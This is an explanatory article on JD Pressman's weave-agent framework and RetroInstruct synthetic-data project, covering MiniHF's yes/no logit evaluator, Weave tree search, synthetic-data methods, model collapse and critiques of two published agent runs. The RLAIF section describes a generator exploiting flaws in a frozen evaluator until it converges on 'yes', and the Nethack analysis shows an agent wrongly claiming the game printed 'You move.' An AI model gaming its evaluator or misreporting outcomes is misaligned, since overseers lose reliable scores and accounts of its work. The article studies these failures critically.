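# Weave-agent and RetroInstruct: JD Pressman's agent framework and synthetic-data project

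## Where the project came from: base models, branching text and MiniHF

Weave-agent is an AI agent, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer by itself. JD (John David) Pressman, a programmer who publishes on GitHub as JD-P, specified it in May 2024 and developed it into 2025. The agent adds blocks of Python code to one long file, runs them, and checks the results with more code and with yes/no questions to a model. RetroInstruct is Pressman's related collection of training text for language models. He intends to keep it royalty-free. Much of it is synthetic data, meaning that a model or a program wrote some or all of the text.

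Pressman designed the two projects to support each other. In the worked example in his *Weave Agent Specification*, the agent builds a part of RetroInstruct that teaches models to draw pictures out of text characters. He also wanted RetroInstruct to teach skills the agent needs, such as debugging. The agent saves its long file after a run, so the file can also become training text.

Pressman had collected data for AI systems before. His *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot* (JD-P) ran on Discord and gathered prompts, the images that AI models made from them, and people's ratings of those images. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* puts the dataset at over 238,000 images and 176,000 ratings, which the contributors released into the public domain. LAION, an organisation that publishes image datasets, trained a small model on the first 5,000 rated images to predict how much people would like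 a picture. It used models of this kind to select the better-looking images from a far larger collection (Schuhmann 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). Pressman's work on text also uses free licensing and a model that stands in for human raters.

### Prompts as imagined documents

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the model isn't trained specifically to answer questions, it may continue a question typed on its own with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

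To get something from a base model, a person has to write the beginning of a document in which that thing would come next. JD-P calls such models "literature simulators" in the README of *MiniHF*, his earlier toolkit, and says the user should ask "what document with the potential to exist contains what we are looking for". The document can be fake, such as an invented autobiography or the printed output of software that nobody wrote, as long as the model can predict the pattern.

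Most people only use language models after instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* traces the method to two lines of research. One recast every language task as text in and text out, and the other found that training on many tasks with explicit instructions improved results on tasks given without worked examples. An instruction-tuned model usually answers a question, so the user no longer has to invent a setting for it. Pressman ended up using base models to write and instruction-tuned models to grade.

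### Cyborgism and Loom

Many of Pressman's ideas about base models came from the circle around Janus, a pseudonymous writer. *The Compleat Cybornaut* credits Janus and Nicholas Kees with introducing cyborgism, a proposal to use language models for research while humans keep control of the dangerous part, agency. Base models drift off topic, hold no stable goal, and produce wildly different text from one sample to the next. A developer who wants an automated research assistant has to fix these problems, and cyborgists argue that each fix moves the system closer to an autonomous agent with goals of its own. They would rather leave the model alone and have a human steer it. The variation then becomes useful, because a person who keeps only the best of twenty samples gets a better one when the samples differ widely.

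Loom is Janus's tool for working this way, published on GitHub as socketteer's *loom*. The user writes a prompt, and Loom generates a chosen number of continuations and stores them as a tree. The user can read along any branch, edit it, delete it, or generate again from any point. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* describes the branches as a kind of multiverse, a set of ways the text might have continued. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had applied the same idea to fiction in *Multiversal views on language models* and tested a GPT-3 writing interface based on it.

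A user can steer the text without typing, by choosing among continuations. Each pick from eight candidates contributes three bits of information, and after a few dozen picks the text can be very far from anything the model would have produced unaided. But the process is slow. To assemble a 2,000-word story in 50-word steps, with eight candidates at each step, the user makes 40 choices and reads 16,000 words.

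Pressman kept Janus's branching and view of the model as a simulator of documents. MiniHF's README cites one of Janus's prompts, written as imitation Python, and the weave-agent code that JD-P (2024) posted that December borrows Janus's term "diegetic interface" for the agent's long file. He also agreed that repeated sampling makes a weak model stronger, since the model sometimes gets things right by chance. He disagreed with Janus about who should choose among the branches. In MiniHF's README, he argues that selecting by hand is a heavy burden and managing a tree of branches is unintuitive, so users will always want to "distill their judgment into a reward model", which scores each text for quality.

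For cyborgists, the work of reading branches is part of the benefit, because it teaches a person what the model tends to do and helps them notice when it does something odd. A reward model that chooses branches preserves some of the person's taste, but the person no longer learns about the model by reading them. Proponents of cyborgism had warned of a constant temptation to record human choices and automate them, which would lead back to building agents. By 2024 Pressman was openly building an agent. In the specification, Pressman counts it as an advantage that people delegate tasks to an agent instead of supervising it, because the program can then spend more computation on each decision without keeping anyone waiting.

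### What MiniHF was for

MiniHF runs language models on the user's own or rented hardware, collects the user's feedback, and tunes the models. Pressman writes in the README that one idea lies behind all of it. An ordinary prompt can only draw on kinds of document that the model already knows something about, so he wanted users to invent the document they wished the model had read, write some of it, and train the model on it.

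A user starts with plain text files. The README suggests writing the first drafts outside MiniHF, since an untuned model may not yet fit the intended style, and moving to the branching interface after a round of tuning. The tuning uses LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If the user has less than about ten megabytes of data, the program mixes in general text from RedPajama, a public corpus, to keep the model from memorising the new files.

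MiniHF trains two such LoRAs on top of a base model like GPT-J or Falcon-40B. The generator writes text, and the evaluator scores it. The first usable versions trained the evaluator on the user's own ratings, using a small scoring component attached to Pythia-1b, but the scores became useful only after many ratings. Pressman then switched to asking a general model a written question. The README lists tuning the evaluator on the user's data as a planned feature, so in the version it documents, users could convey their judgment to the evaluator only as far as they could phrase it as a question.

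### The logit evaluator

In the README's example the question is whether a story is becoming, or has already become, a wedding party. MiniHF places the story's prompt and the new passage inside a longer text, adds the question, and instructs the model to answer only yes or no. The program does not wait for a written reply. It reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next token, and compares them:

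score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" gets a probability of 0.60, "no" gets 0.15, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.25, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.80.

JD-P's README for the later dataset, *RetroInstruct*, states the comparison as relative log odds, the natural logarithm of P(yes) / P(no), which here is the logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The logistic function turns 1.39 back into 0.80, so the two forms carry the same information, and they rank any set of texts in the same order. The name comes from logits, the raw scores a model computes before converting them into probabilities. The log odds are the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".

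A graded score is much more useful than a plain yes because it can rank two passages that would both pass. Changing the grader only requires rewriting a sentence, not collecting new ratings. However, the fraction doesn't reflect the total probability of the two words. Probabilities of 0.006 and 0.0015 also give 0.80, even though a model with those values was very unlikely to answer the question.

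To set broader standards, Pressman wrote what he calls a constitution, after Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method in which a model ranks responses by how well they fit written principles. Each of his principles is a yes/no question with a weight and a desired answer. One sample question is whether a reply shows the scholarship and wisdom of a character named Hermes.

### Weave search

With a score for any passage, a program can do the choosing that Loom leaves to a person. Weave, MiniHF's tree search, goes roughly like this:

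1. Expand: the generator writes several short continuations of the current text.
2. Score: the evaluator rates each of them.
3. Select: the program keeps the branch or branches with the best scores.
4. Repeat: the generator extends what is left, until the text is long enough or the computing budget runs out.

If four continuations of the story score 0.35, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.20 on the wedding question, a search that keeps one branch continues from the second. The settings in the later weave-agent code fit this outline. They control how many continuations to write, how many branches to keep and how far to look ahead.

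Looking ahead matters because the sentence that scores best now can lead to worse text later. If the continuations of the 0.80 branch average 0.50 and those of the 0.55 branch average 0.70, a search that passes these later results back up the tree would now prefer the branch it first ranked lower. Pressman calls Weave a Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that estimate the worth of a branch from samples further down. He says averaging also has a practical use, because it makes it possible to estimate the worth of branches too long for the evaluator to read whole.

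Others were developing similar designs at about the same time. Pressman notes the resemblance to Tree of Thoughts, a method by Yao and colleagues, and says he had not read their paper when he designed Weave. The search can only select from what the generator writes, and it will favour whatever the evaluator overrates.

### RLAIF, the "yes" collapse and synthetic data

Weave improves one text at a time without changing the model. To improve the model itself, MiniHF offers reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's judgments supply the reward. In each pass of the training loop, the generator writes a response of 128 to 256 tokens to a prompt from a prompt bank. The evaluator then scores the response using the constitution's questions, and the program adjusts the generator's LoRA to make high-scoring responses more likely.

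The evaluator stays frozen throughout. If it changed along with the generator, its standards could drift towards whatever the generator was already producing, and the two would reinforce each other. Each has its own LoRA, so one base model can serve both roles. Pressman describes the model as holding two perspectives at once, updating itself "according to a value set without compromising those values".

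The method fell short of that. The same README warns that after too much tuning the model converges on saying "yes". Pressman blames the yes/no setup without explaining the mechanism. A likely explanation is that the evaluator is itself a text predictor, so a response full of the word "yes" probably makes another "yes" more likely as the next token, whatever the question was. Freezing the evaluator keeps its scoring fixed but doesn't stop the generator from being repeatedly rewarded for exploiting flaws in that scoring.

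Pressman later changed his mind for a different reason. In the RetroInstruct README, he recalls making a replayable version of the training run, which saved every text it used so that he could repeat the same updates on a fresh copy of the model. It then became obvious to him that "RLAIF is fundamentally a synthetic data method". Nearly all the computation went into writing and grading texts rather than updating the model. Each RLAIF run therefore produced a training corpus, which was discarded without the replay feature.

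Unlike training on a saved corpus, RLAIF learns online, so each new response comes from a model that has already learned from the last one. Pressman came to think that this mostly hindered training, because it amplifies the poor attempts of a model that doesn't understand the task well. His example is Morpheus, a format for dialogue between several personas. RLAIF would teach it from 256 tokens of unguided writing and a fuzzy question about whether the text follows the format, whereas a formal grammar could reject every malformed sample. The bank of prompts also limits RLAIF, since training can only reward behaviour that turns up in the responses. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem by starting from models already tuned on instructions.

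He also cites Teknium, a developer of the OpenHermes models, who reached the top of the Hugging Face leaderboards with plain training on good data before trying reinforcement learning. Pressman concludes from this that fancy reinforcement learning is mostly a way for authors to signal their intelligence, though it is useful for smoothing a model that already has a solid foundation. His reasons don't support so broad a conclusion, because they are objections to short samples, vague graders and thin prompt banks. A reinforcement learning run on long tasks with exact tests would avoid at least the first two problems. He also gives no side-by-side measurement of the two approaches.

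The argument was enough for Pressman to stop asking how to get RLAIF to do a task and ask instead, "How do I make a good synthetic generation pipeline for this task?" In his plan for a new Morpheus corpus, a Weave search guided by the constitution writes the examples, and he reads them and saves the better ones before any model trains on them. RLAIF is an optional last step. He set out to build the RetroInstruct dataset using this plan and backtranslation, which starts from a good answer and generates the question.

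## How RetroInstruct makes training text

RetroInstruct is meant both to supply instruction data and to show other people how to make it for new tasks. To keep the collection royalty-free, Pressman takes source texts from the public domain where he can and generates text only with openly licensed models. Many developers have trained on replies from GPT-4 or similar commercial models. Pressman notes in the README that this usually violates the provider's terms of service, but he thinks the basic problem is checking whether the replies are correct.

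The parts Pressman has built include a word-parts set, which relates words and phrases to the simpler ideas that make them up; a set of grading rubrics; and Easy Prose Repair Diffs, which teaches a model to correct damaged text. In the December 2024 README, he still described the dataset as "not currently done" and asked for collaborators. The conversation corpus for Morpheus was still only planned. He intended to generate samples in bulk and spot-check them at random once the pipeline was reliable enough to run without his reading every one.

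The debugging material also did not exist yet when JD-P wrote the weave-agent specification. The material was meant to cover stating a problem, gathering observations, forming hypotheses, and testing new ways to solve the problem. For the text-drawing component, the specification requires sources that comply with copyright law, a collection method that fits a budget of $1,000, and extra fields that describe each picture so that a user can ask a model for it.

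### Four kinds of synthetic data

In a July 2024 guide on minihf.com, Pressman ranks four kinds of synthetic text data from most to least reliable: formal verification, backtranslation, rejection sampling with a classifier, and prompting alone.

Formal verification means that a program checks whether a sample is right. Pressman's usual example is Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. If a model writes a hundred bad proofs for every good one, the bad ones use computing time but never reach the corpus. A parser can likewise reject every malformed document in JSON, a common data format. The guarantee covers only what the program tests, so a valid JSON file can still be full of false statements.

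Backtranslation ranks second because it starts with an answer that is already good. Given "The sky is blue", the model writes the question "What color is the sky?", and the training example puts the question first. A longer version starts with a well-written essay under a permissive licence. The model summarises the essay into an outline and the outline into a prompt. The training example reverses this order, so a model trained on it learns to go from a prompt to an outline to an essay. The model that builds the example doesn't have to write the essay, which is still the work of a competent writer.

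This works because many tasks are easier in one direction than the other. Pressman noticed that Mixtral, an openly licensed model, was better at breaking a word into component concepts than at guessing the word from those concepts. He based the word-parts set partly on this, using Mixtral's breakdowns to make examples of guessing the word. When a word implied a series of steps, Mixtral tended to break it down into a plan, which Pressman took as a sign that analysing concepts and planning are related skills.

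Others had results with backtranslation on a much larger scale. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, a model tuned on a small amount of seed data writes instructions for human-written web documents and then selects the best pairs. After two rounds, a LLaMA model trained on this data beat every other LLaMA-based model on the Alpaca leaderboard that wasn't trained on a stronger model's outputs. That work used ClueWeb, a paid collection of web pages, and hand-written rules for extracting text from them. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) replaces ClueWeb with documents that others had already cleaned. These results support backtranslation from human-written text, but in RetroInstruct a model sometimes writes the "answer" too.

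Prompting alone is the least reliable method because it depends entirely on how often the prompt works. Much of the rubric set was made this way. Pressman prompted a model by hand to get 128 topics, had it generate a central question for each, broke each question into a rubric of more specific items, and then generated a prompt that could have introduced the task. A template joins the pieces. He calls this a generalisation of backtranslation because the opening prompt is generated last. He splits the work into steps because, he says, a model asked to do everything in one pass would fail far more often. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that a rubric is good.

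Pressman had good reason to keep the pieces small. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training that synthetic data worked at that stage only once GPT-4-class models arrived, and that models like Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were not reliable enough. Pressman's licensing rule excluded GPT-4 itself.

### What a fallible classifier adds

Rejection sampling with a classifier is a middle option between backtranslation and prompting alone. A model generates many samples, and only those the classifier accepts enter the corpus. For prose, the classifier is usually the logit evaluator, the yes/no grader from MiniHF.

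Pressman gives a figure for how much this helps. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time, the classifier is right 80% of the time, and they err independently. A sample gets in if it is good and the classifier judges it correctly (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or if it is bad and the classifier misjudges it (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The share of accepted samples that are good is therefore

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94.12%

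and the filter accepts 68% of everything generated. Pressman's text has the classifier being "incorrect" 80% of the time, which is evidently a slip. A classifier that bad would give 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), so only half of the accepted samples would be good.

Two unreliable judgments together reduce the error rate from 20% to about 6%, but half of the rejected samples were fine. A second classifier of the same quality, again independent, would raise the share of accepted samples that are good to 0.512 / 0.520, or 98.5%, while accepting 52% of all samples.

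This result depends mostly on the classifier's errors being independent of the generator's. If a model writes a false sentence because it learned the falsehood as fact, the same model or a close relative will probably also accept the sentence when grading. In the table, the generator and the classifier are each right 80% of the time overall, and only the rate at which the classifier accepts the generator's bad samples changes.

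| Bad samples the classifier accepts | Good and accepted | Bad and accepted | Total accepted | Good among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 68% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 80% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 92% | 82.6% |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 100% | 80.0% |

In the last row the two make exactly the same mistakes, so the filter accepts everything. A developer could mistake the rising acceptance rate for an improvement in the pipeline. To find out which row applies, someone has to read accepted samples and count the bad ones. Pressman's random spot checks would serve this purpose if he recorded the counts.

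The figure also depends on how often the generator succeeds. At a success rate of only 20%, the same classifier with independent errors accepts equal amounts of good and bad text. Pressman's habit of improving the prompt before filtering therefore makes sense.

Pressman also wants RetroInstruct to improve the classifier. Text-analysis libraries such as spaCy can answer some questions about a passage by algorithm, and a simple function can count its characters, so a program can produce yes/no training examples with labels known to be correct. He expects a model trained on enough of these to improve on questions that no algorithm can settle, though he gives no test of this. For harder questions, he suggests combining answers to easier ones. For example, a model that can't tell whether a scene conveys rage may be able to tell whether someone in it harms or destroys something, and several such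 answers together can supply a label for the original question. If a model answers correctly only when the prompt is worded awkwardly, its answers can become training data for the plainer wording.

### Easy Prose Repair Diffs from start to finish

Easy Prose Repair Diffs combines most of these ideas. A diff is a standard format programmers use to record changes to a text. Lines to remove start with a minus sign, and lines to add start with a plus sign. A model trained to write diffs can fix one sentence without repeating the whole document. In the specification, Pressman calls this a simple first tool for an agent, which could use it to edit its own context at any point.

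The source text comes from the base version of Mixtral 8x22B, which wrote passages in Pressman's style. This keeps the component within the licensing rule, because the model is open and the style is his own. The passages are the "answers" in the backtranslation. A program then damages a copy of each passage. Suppose the original has the sentence "The evaluator reads each branch and scores it before the search continues." The damaged copy might misspell one word and double another. Comparing the two versions then gives the repair:

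```
-The evaluator raeds each branch and and scores it before the search continues.
+The evaluator reads each branch and scores it before the search continues.
```

The sentence is invented for illustration, and a full diff also marks where in the file the change belongs. A template combines the damaged passage with a request to repair it. The final training row puts these first and the diff after them, so the model learns to produce the repair from the damaged passage.

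A program can easily break a sentence, and because it still has the original, the diff restores the sentence exactly. This makes the repair step nearly as reliable as formal verification, and no model had to find or correct an error at any stage.

The quality of the source passages is less certain. If Mixtral wrote a clumsy or false sentence, the model learns from that row to leave it alone, because the original counts as correct by definition. Mechanical damage also differs from the mistakes people make, so a model could become very good at spotting doubled words and still miss a paragraph that contradicts the one before it. The word "easy" in the name is fair, and a harder version would need an equally clean way to damage a passage's reasoning.

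### Does training on model output ruin models?

A model wrote much of RetroInstruct, so one objection is that training on it could cause model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) defines model collapse as the progressive loss of performance and diversity in models trained repeatedly on their own outputs. These models eventually produce uniform and often meaningless text.

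When models are trained on generated text, rare facts disappear first. If one text in a thousand mentions a fact, a random sample of a thousand texts has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact can't learn it, and neither can the next model, trained on the first one's output. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the best-known work on this, by Shumailov and colleagues, who found "irreversible defects" after indiscriminate training on generated text. It also describes a theoretical result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

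Synthetic data is widely used, even though the 0.1% result, taken at face value, would rule out RetroInstruct and most other current training sets. Frere, Raffel and colleagues (2026) call it a standard component in training large language models. They generated over a trillion tokens by rephrasing web text, and found that structured forms such as tables, FAQs, tutorials and maths problems consistently beat both curated web text and earlier synthetic methods. Patel (2026) found that pre-training on FineInstructions, a synthetic instruction dataset, led to better scores on benchmarks of free-form answers than standard pre-training on the same number of tokens.

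These findings conflict less than they seem to. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) points out that the earlier studies of collapse assumed nobody filters the synthetic data, whereas practitioners often do. Rephrasing also starts each pass from outside documents rather than from the model's earlier output. RetroInstruct is safer on both counts when it backtranslates from public-domain text. The risk is higher when a model writes the source passages, although one round of this is still far from the repeated loop in which collapse appears.

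### Pressman's three replies

In the README, Pressman answers a sceptic who can't believe that a model improves by training on its own outputs, since it must already know whatever it writes. Two of his replies address this objection. Another addresses a separate worry, the prediction in the collapse literature that such training harms the model.

Pressman argues that a model can do more inside a tree search or an agent loop than in a single attempt, and that training on the results moves the new ability into what the model does "on instinct alone". Simple arithmetic supports the first claim when a reliable test exists. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time, and a test can pick out the success. Search engines and other tools can also bring in facts that the model never had. But if the only judge is another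 prompt to the same model, the search can't find anything better than that judge can recognise. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, cites studies in which verification or correctness labels make synthetic data useful, and others that find limits to self-improvement or reversals during post-training.

Pressman next replies that the person writing the prompt supplies much of the knowledge. He imagines that pasting a certain string of random-looking bytes before an equation lets a model solve algebra it normally can't. Training the model on those solutions, with a plain request in place of the bytes, would obviously teach it some algebra. A careful prompt does the same to a lesser degree, so prompting is an efficient way to turn a person's knowledge into training text.

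The thought experiment shows that "the model wrote it" and "the model already knew it" are separate claims. It is little evidence of how much an ordinary prompt contributes, because the bytes are simply assumed to be powerful. A few hundred words can convey a format, a standard or a method, but not many facts. The results of Frere and colleagues fit this limited claim, since people chose the useful formats and the web pages supplied the content. Some of their gain may also come from what the generating model knew, so it can't all be credited to the choice of format.

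Pressman answers the worry about collapse by arguing that errors build up only if sampling introduces more of them than checking removes. He again uses Lean as the example, and there he is plainly right, because Lean lets no invalid proof through. The argument gets much weaker when the checker is less reliable. In his example, sampling produces a hundred junk proofs for every good one. A classifier that is right 80% of the time would accept, on average, 20 junk proofs for every 0.8 good ones, so under 4% of the resulting corpus would be valid.

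Recent theory supports the principle under certain conditions. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* works out when retraining on filtered data strictly improves a model in the short term, which depends on the number of synthetic samples, the selectivity of the filter, and the bias of the verifier. Verifier bias is the worry for RetroInstruct, since it would pull the corpus towards the verifier's biases on every round, much as MiniHF's tuning drifted towards "yes". *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies whether verification alone, with no new real responses, can make a model's own samples useful to it, but in linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model. The paper also cites experiments in which a verified subset did much better than unverified synthetic data and, in some settings, better than the full human-written set.

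Collapse also involves a loss of variety, which counting errors doesn't measure. A model trained on a thousand correct proofs of nearly the same theorem would still become narrower. Filtering can make this worse, because a classifier is likely to be least sure about unusual text and may reject it along with the bad text. Pressman's methods help somewhat, since the 128 topics spread the rubrics over many subjects and the public-domain sources add variety that doesn't come from a model. However, he doesn't measure the diversity of the result, and in his third reply he treats a low error rate as if it were enough.

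No one seems to have published a measurement of how training on RetroInstruct affects a model. A fairly cheap test by current standards would be to tune two copies of a base model, one on RetroInstruct and one on the same number of tokens from another openly licensed instruction set, and compare them on repairing prose, applying rubrics and following ordinary requests. Tuning a third copy on the samples Pressman's filters rejected would show how much the filtering contributes.

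## How weave-agent acts, checks itself and records its runs

Weave-agent went through three designs between May and December 2024. In all three, the agent is supposed to state what it expects to see, then check whether that happened before moving on. The designs differ mainly in how the agent keeps track of its plan.

### From a stack to a tree

In the specification, JD-P describes a planner that works on a stack, here an ordered list of steps. Each step has an expectation (what the agent should observe if the step works), an action, and a set of yes/no evaluations. The goal goes in first, as a step with no action. When the goal is to make the text-drawing dataset, the goal's evaluations check whether the project folder contains a training file and whether that file loads as valid JSON.

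The planner then runs a loop before it acts at all:

1. It asks the model, as the logit evaluator does, whether carrying out the current stack would make the goal's evaluations pass.
2. If the answer is no, the model diagnoses what is wrong with the plan.
3. The model inserts or changes a step, and the loop starts again.

When the stack is empty, the diagnosis is that the plan has no starting point, so the planner first inserts a step that creates a project directory. Once the model judges that the plan would work, the agent carries out the steps one at a time and asks the evaluation questions about the real results. If a result doesn't meet an expectation, the planner repairs the stack.

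Pressman took this from active inference and predictive coding, theories in which an agent constantly compares its predictions with what it senses. He also chose it because he thought models were better at telling whether two things are the same than at spotting problems unprompted, and an explicit expectation gives them something to compare. The planning stage is less reliable than the checks on real results because it measures only whether the model thinks the plan will work. The specification suggests combining the answers with a rule like Bayes' theorem but doesn't settle on a method.

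The second design was a flat chain of code blocks with a task board. Each sub-task was a card, and the agent was supposed to choose the current card and flag any that were blocked or rested on a false premise. In comments in the December code, JD-P (2024) explains why he abandoned this design. The agent did not update the board unless prompted, so he added a stage to the loop for this. The agent could then get stuck in that stage, trying to resolve the same task repeatedly. It also marked tasks as finished too early. He required it to pass tests before marking a task finished, but this limited its ability to set its own tasks. Returning from a blocked task to its parent was clumsy and manual.

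The third design came from watching the agent try to write an action as a program with subroutines, run out of space, and call subroutines that didn't exist. Pressman thought the strategy looked good and wanted the framework to support it. He realised that if the agent no longer changed goals in the middle of a task, a task would be much like a function call, with a series of steps and an expected type of return value. In the December code, an agent can therefore create subagents, each with a description, a time budget, tests and a schema for the value it must return. Pressman expected this kind of planning to come naturally to any model trained on code, since that code includes many programs with subroutines.

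The published code doesn't show the subagent tree in use. In the tic-tac-toe run, the agent never delegates to a subagent of its own. The method for returning a result to the caller also uses an undefined variable, `schema`, so calling the method would apparently cause an error.

### Why the agent acts through Python

Many agents act by filling in a fixed form for each tool. Weave-agent writes a Python program instead, and JD-P gives four reasons:

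- A program groups many small actions into one coherent movement, so the model doesn't get stuck on details by choosing each one in the moment.
- Models have had a great deal of training on code and little or none on most other interfaces.
- Python libraries already exist for almost any task that a program can handle as text.
- A long Python file is what Janus would call a "diegetic interface", one that belongs to the world of the text itself.

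The last reason follows from Pressman's view of models as simulators of documents. A model that reads a page of a novel may continue the novel. If the page appears as an observation inside a labelled block of a program, the natural continuation is the program's next block. Pressman hoped this format would remind the model that it has a perspective outside whatever it is looking at.

Pressman describes the agent as roughly a version of ReAct, in which a model alternates between written reasoning, actions and observations. Weave-agent adds the explicit expectation and the evaluations. Its use of general programs comes from Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, and Cradle, which controls software by writing out mouse and keyboard inputs. Voyager saves only programs that work in its skill library, whereas weave-agent's memory keeps both failed and successful blocks. CodeAct,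 another agent design from 2024, also acts by writing executable Python. By 2026, agents that write and run code are common.

### One tick

A tick in the December code goes through these stages:

1. **Reminder and observations.** The program runs the observation programs, such as one that fetches the game board. It then builds a map of the current tasks, with their test results and remaining time, and adds the map and the observations to the file.
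2. **Orientation.** The model writes a discussion in the Morpheus format. The first persona compares the last result with the last expectation, others offer hypotheses or point to evidence, and the final one lists the next steps. The program doesn't execute this block.
3. **Action.** The model writes a function and registers it, and the program runs it immediately. After an error the model can try again, up to three attempts in total.
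4. **Expectation.** The model describes what success and failure would look like.
5. **Observation changes.** The model can add or remove observation programs for the next tick.
6. **Evaluation.** The model writes a check on the action, either an ordinary test or a question for the logit evaluator.
7. **Outcome.** The program runs the checks and records the results in a table.

The action therefore runs before the model writes the expectation, which reverses the order in the specification. The expectation can still be a real prediction, because the model usually doesn't see the action's result until the outcome block. But writing it can no longer prevent a bad action, and if the action has already put an error into the file, the model can read that error before writing the expectation.

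A Weave search produces each block the model writes, using a question specific to that type of block. Orientation gets four times the usual search budget:

| Setting | Orientation | Other blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per continuation | 256 | 256 |
| Total search budget | 288 | 72 |
| Budget per round | 96 | 24 |
| Continuations per expansion | 32 | 16 |
| Branches kept | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum lookahead | 3 | 3 |
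| Temperature (randomness) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model can't read an ever-growing file, so the program shows it the last 60 blocks. The program also always includes the first two blocks, which contain the agent's source code and a demonstration tick prepared in advance. Each tick takes about ten blocks, so the model sees about six ticks of history.

The agent searches for older blocks with BM25, a keyword search that ranks blocks by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The model writes the queries. In the tic-tac-toe run it often searched for blocks tagged "tictactoe", but the December code tagged every block "placeholder", so that part of the query couldn't match anything. By January 2025 Pressman had replaced the tags, and the model instead wrote two descriptions of each block, one of its content and one of its context. This slowed the agent down. Adding an error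 block took under a tenth of a second in December and usually six to eleven seconds in January.

### A win at tic-tac-toe

On 23 December 2024 Pressman published a run in which the agent plays tic-tac-toe against a simple program. The rendered trace doesn't show which language model the user chose when starting the agent. The demonstration tick plays X in the centre square, the opponent plays in the top left, and the agent then takes over with a six-hour budget.

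Its first orientation block sensibly suggests taking a corner, but one of its two example corners is the top left, where the opponent has already played. The file still records "Yes. (89.832%)" as the answer to the evaluator's question, which is whether the block is a discussion with high-quality reasoning that identifies the main features of the problem and ends with a reasonable solution.

The action failed three times in a row because the model tried to register its function with `subagent.add_action` instead of `self.add_action`, which the demonstration used. The framework's own hint was also wrong, giving `agent.add_action`. Pressman had corrected the hint by January.

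On the second tick the model used the right word and took the bottom-right corner. It then made the same mistake in the evaluation, which ended the tick without an outcome. The code seems to allow three attempts at an evaluation too, but it doesn't retry after this kind of error. In the next orientation, the model wrongly concluded that the corner move had failed, although the new X was on the board. That orientation scored 89.575%.

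The opponent now had two in a row along the top. The model wrote two programs meant to choose a strategic move, and both crashed. It went back to its earlier function, which picks a free corner at random, and of the two free corners it happened to pick the one that blocked the opponent. After the opponent's reply, both sides could win on their next move. The fourth orientation, which scored 85.354%, described the opponent's move as no immediate threat and didn't mention the agent's own winning moves. After another naming error, the model wrote a program to analyse a coded message, which had nothing to do with the game, so the Python frame hadn't kept it on task. The third attempt used the random-corner function again. Only one corner was left, and taking it won the game.

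The agent made three moves in about 22 minutes. Three of its eleven action blocks worked. Six of the eight failures came from using the wrong name. The search had no good way to avoid these failures, because the question for action blocks covers delegation, progress on the problem and use of tools, but not whether the code will run.

The scores bear this out, since the failed actions scored higher on average than the ones that worked. The percentage seems to belong to the printed answer, which the program appears to draw at random according to the two probabilities, so "No. (36%)" would mean a 64% probability of "yes". On that reading, the eight failed actions had an average "yes" probability of 51%, and the three that worked averaged 37%. If every percentage were instead the probability of "yes", the averages would be 58% for the failures and 45% for the successes. Eleven blocks are a small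 sample, but the evaluator clearly wasn't identifying working code here.

### Stuck on a wall in Nethack

The second run, *Weave-Agent gets stuck on a wall playing Nethack* (2025), dates from 19 January. Nethack is a dungeon game drawn in text characters, in which the keys h, j, k and l move the player left, down, up and right. The agent's task was to beat the game. This rendered file also has no field for the model's name.

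The first problem came from an instruction in the demonstration to use a method called `send_command`. The game tool only had `send_keys`, so the agent's early attempts crashed. Once the game had started, the player stood directly above the bottom wall of a small room, and the agent decided to press j, which would walk the player into the wall.

For a long time it didn't even do that. Its function first checked that the screen showed the dungeon level and the text "[Weaver the Rhizotomist]", the character's name and role. The game prints a space before the closing bracket, so the text never matched. Several versions also required a screen line to equal the text rather than contain it. Either mistake made the function stop before it pressed the key.

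The agent concluded that the game needed more time to respond. Over eleven actions it raised the planned wait from zero to ten seconds, but each time the function stopped before the wait began. From the six-second version onwards, an error in the file showed that the check on the character or dungeon level had failed. The error appeared four times, and the agent did not mention it in any of the orientations that followed.

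If the percentages are read the same way, the evaluator gave the reasoning in all 18 orientation blocks up to block 196 a "yes" probability between 77% and 96%. The highest score, 95.926%, went to a block that proposed raising the wait from three seconds to four. These blocks look like careful debugging, with numbered hypotheses and a plan for each result. When the evaluator is asked about high-quality reasoning, text in that form can score well even if the explanation is wrong, and the evaluator had no independent way to find out why the key hadn't worked.

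The ordinary tests weren't much better, because the model wrote them to look for the words "You move." on the assumption that the game would print this after a successful step. At block 163 the agent finally pressed l, without the faulty check, and the player moved into a doorway with a corridor beyond it. The action function compared the screen before and after and correctly reported a change, but the separate evaluation looked for "You move." and reported failure.

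In the next orientation, the agent recognised that the player had moved, but took this as evidence of a fault specific to j. It went back to j, actually pressing it this time, and the wall stopped the player. In a later orientation, which scored 85.203%, the agent wrongly claimed that the game had displayed "You move." after the successful step. At block 197, about 86 minutes into the six-hour budget, the agent was trying j with a 15-second wait and had not yet hypothesised that a wall was in the way.

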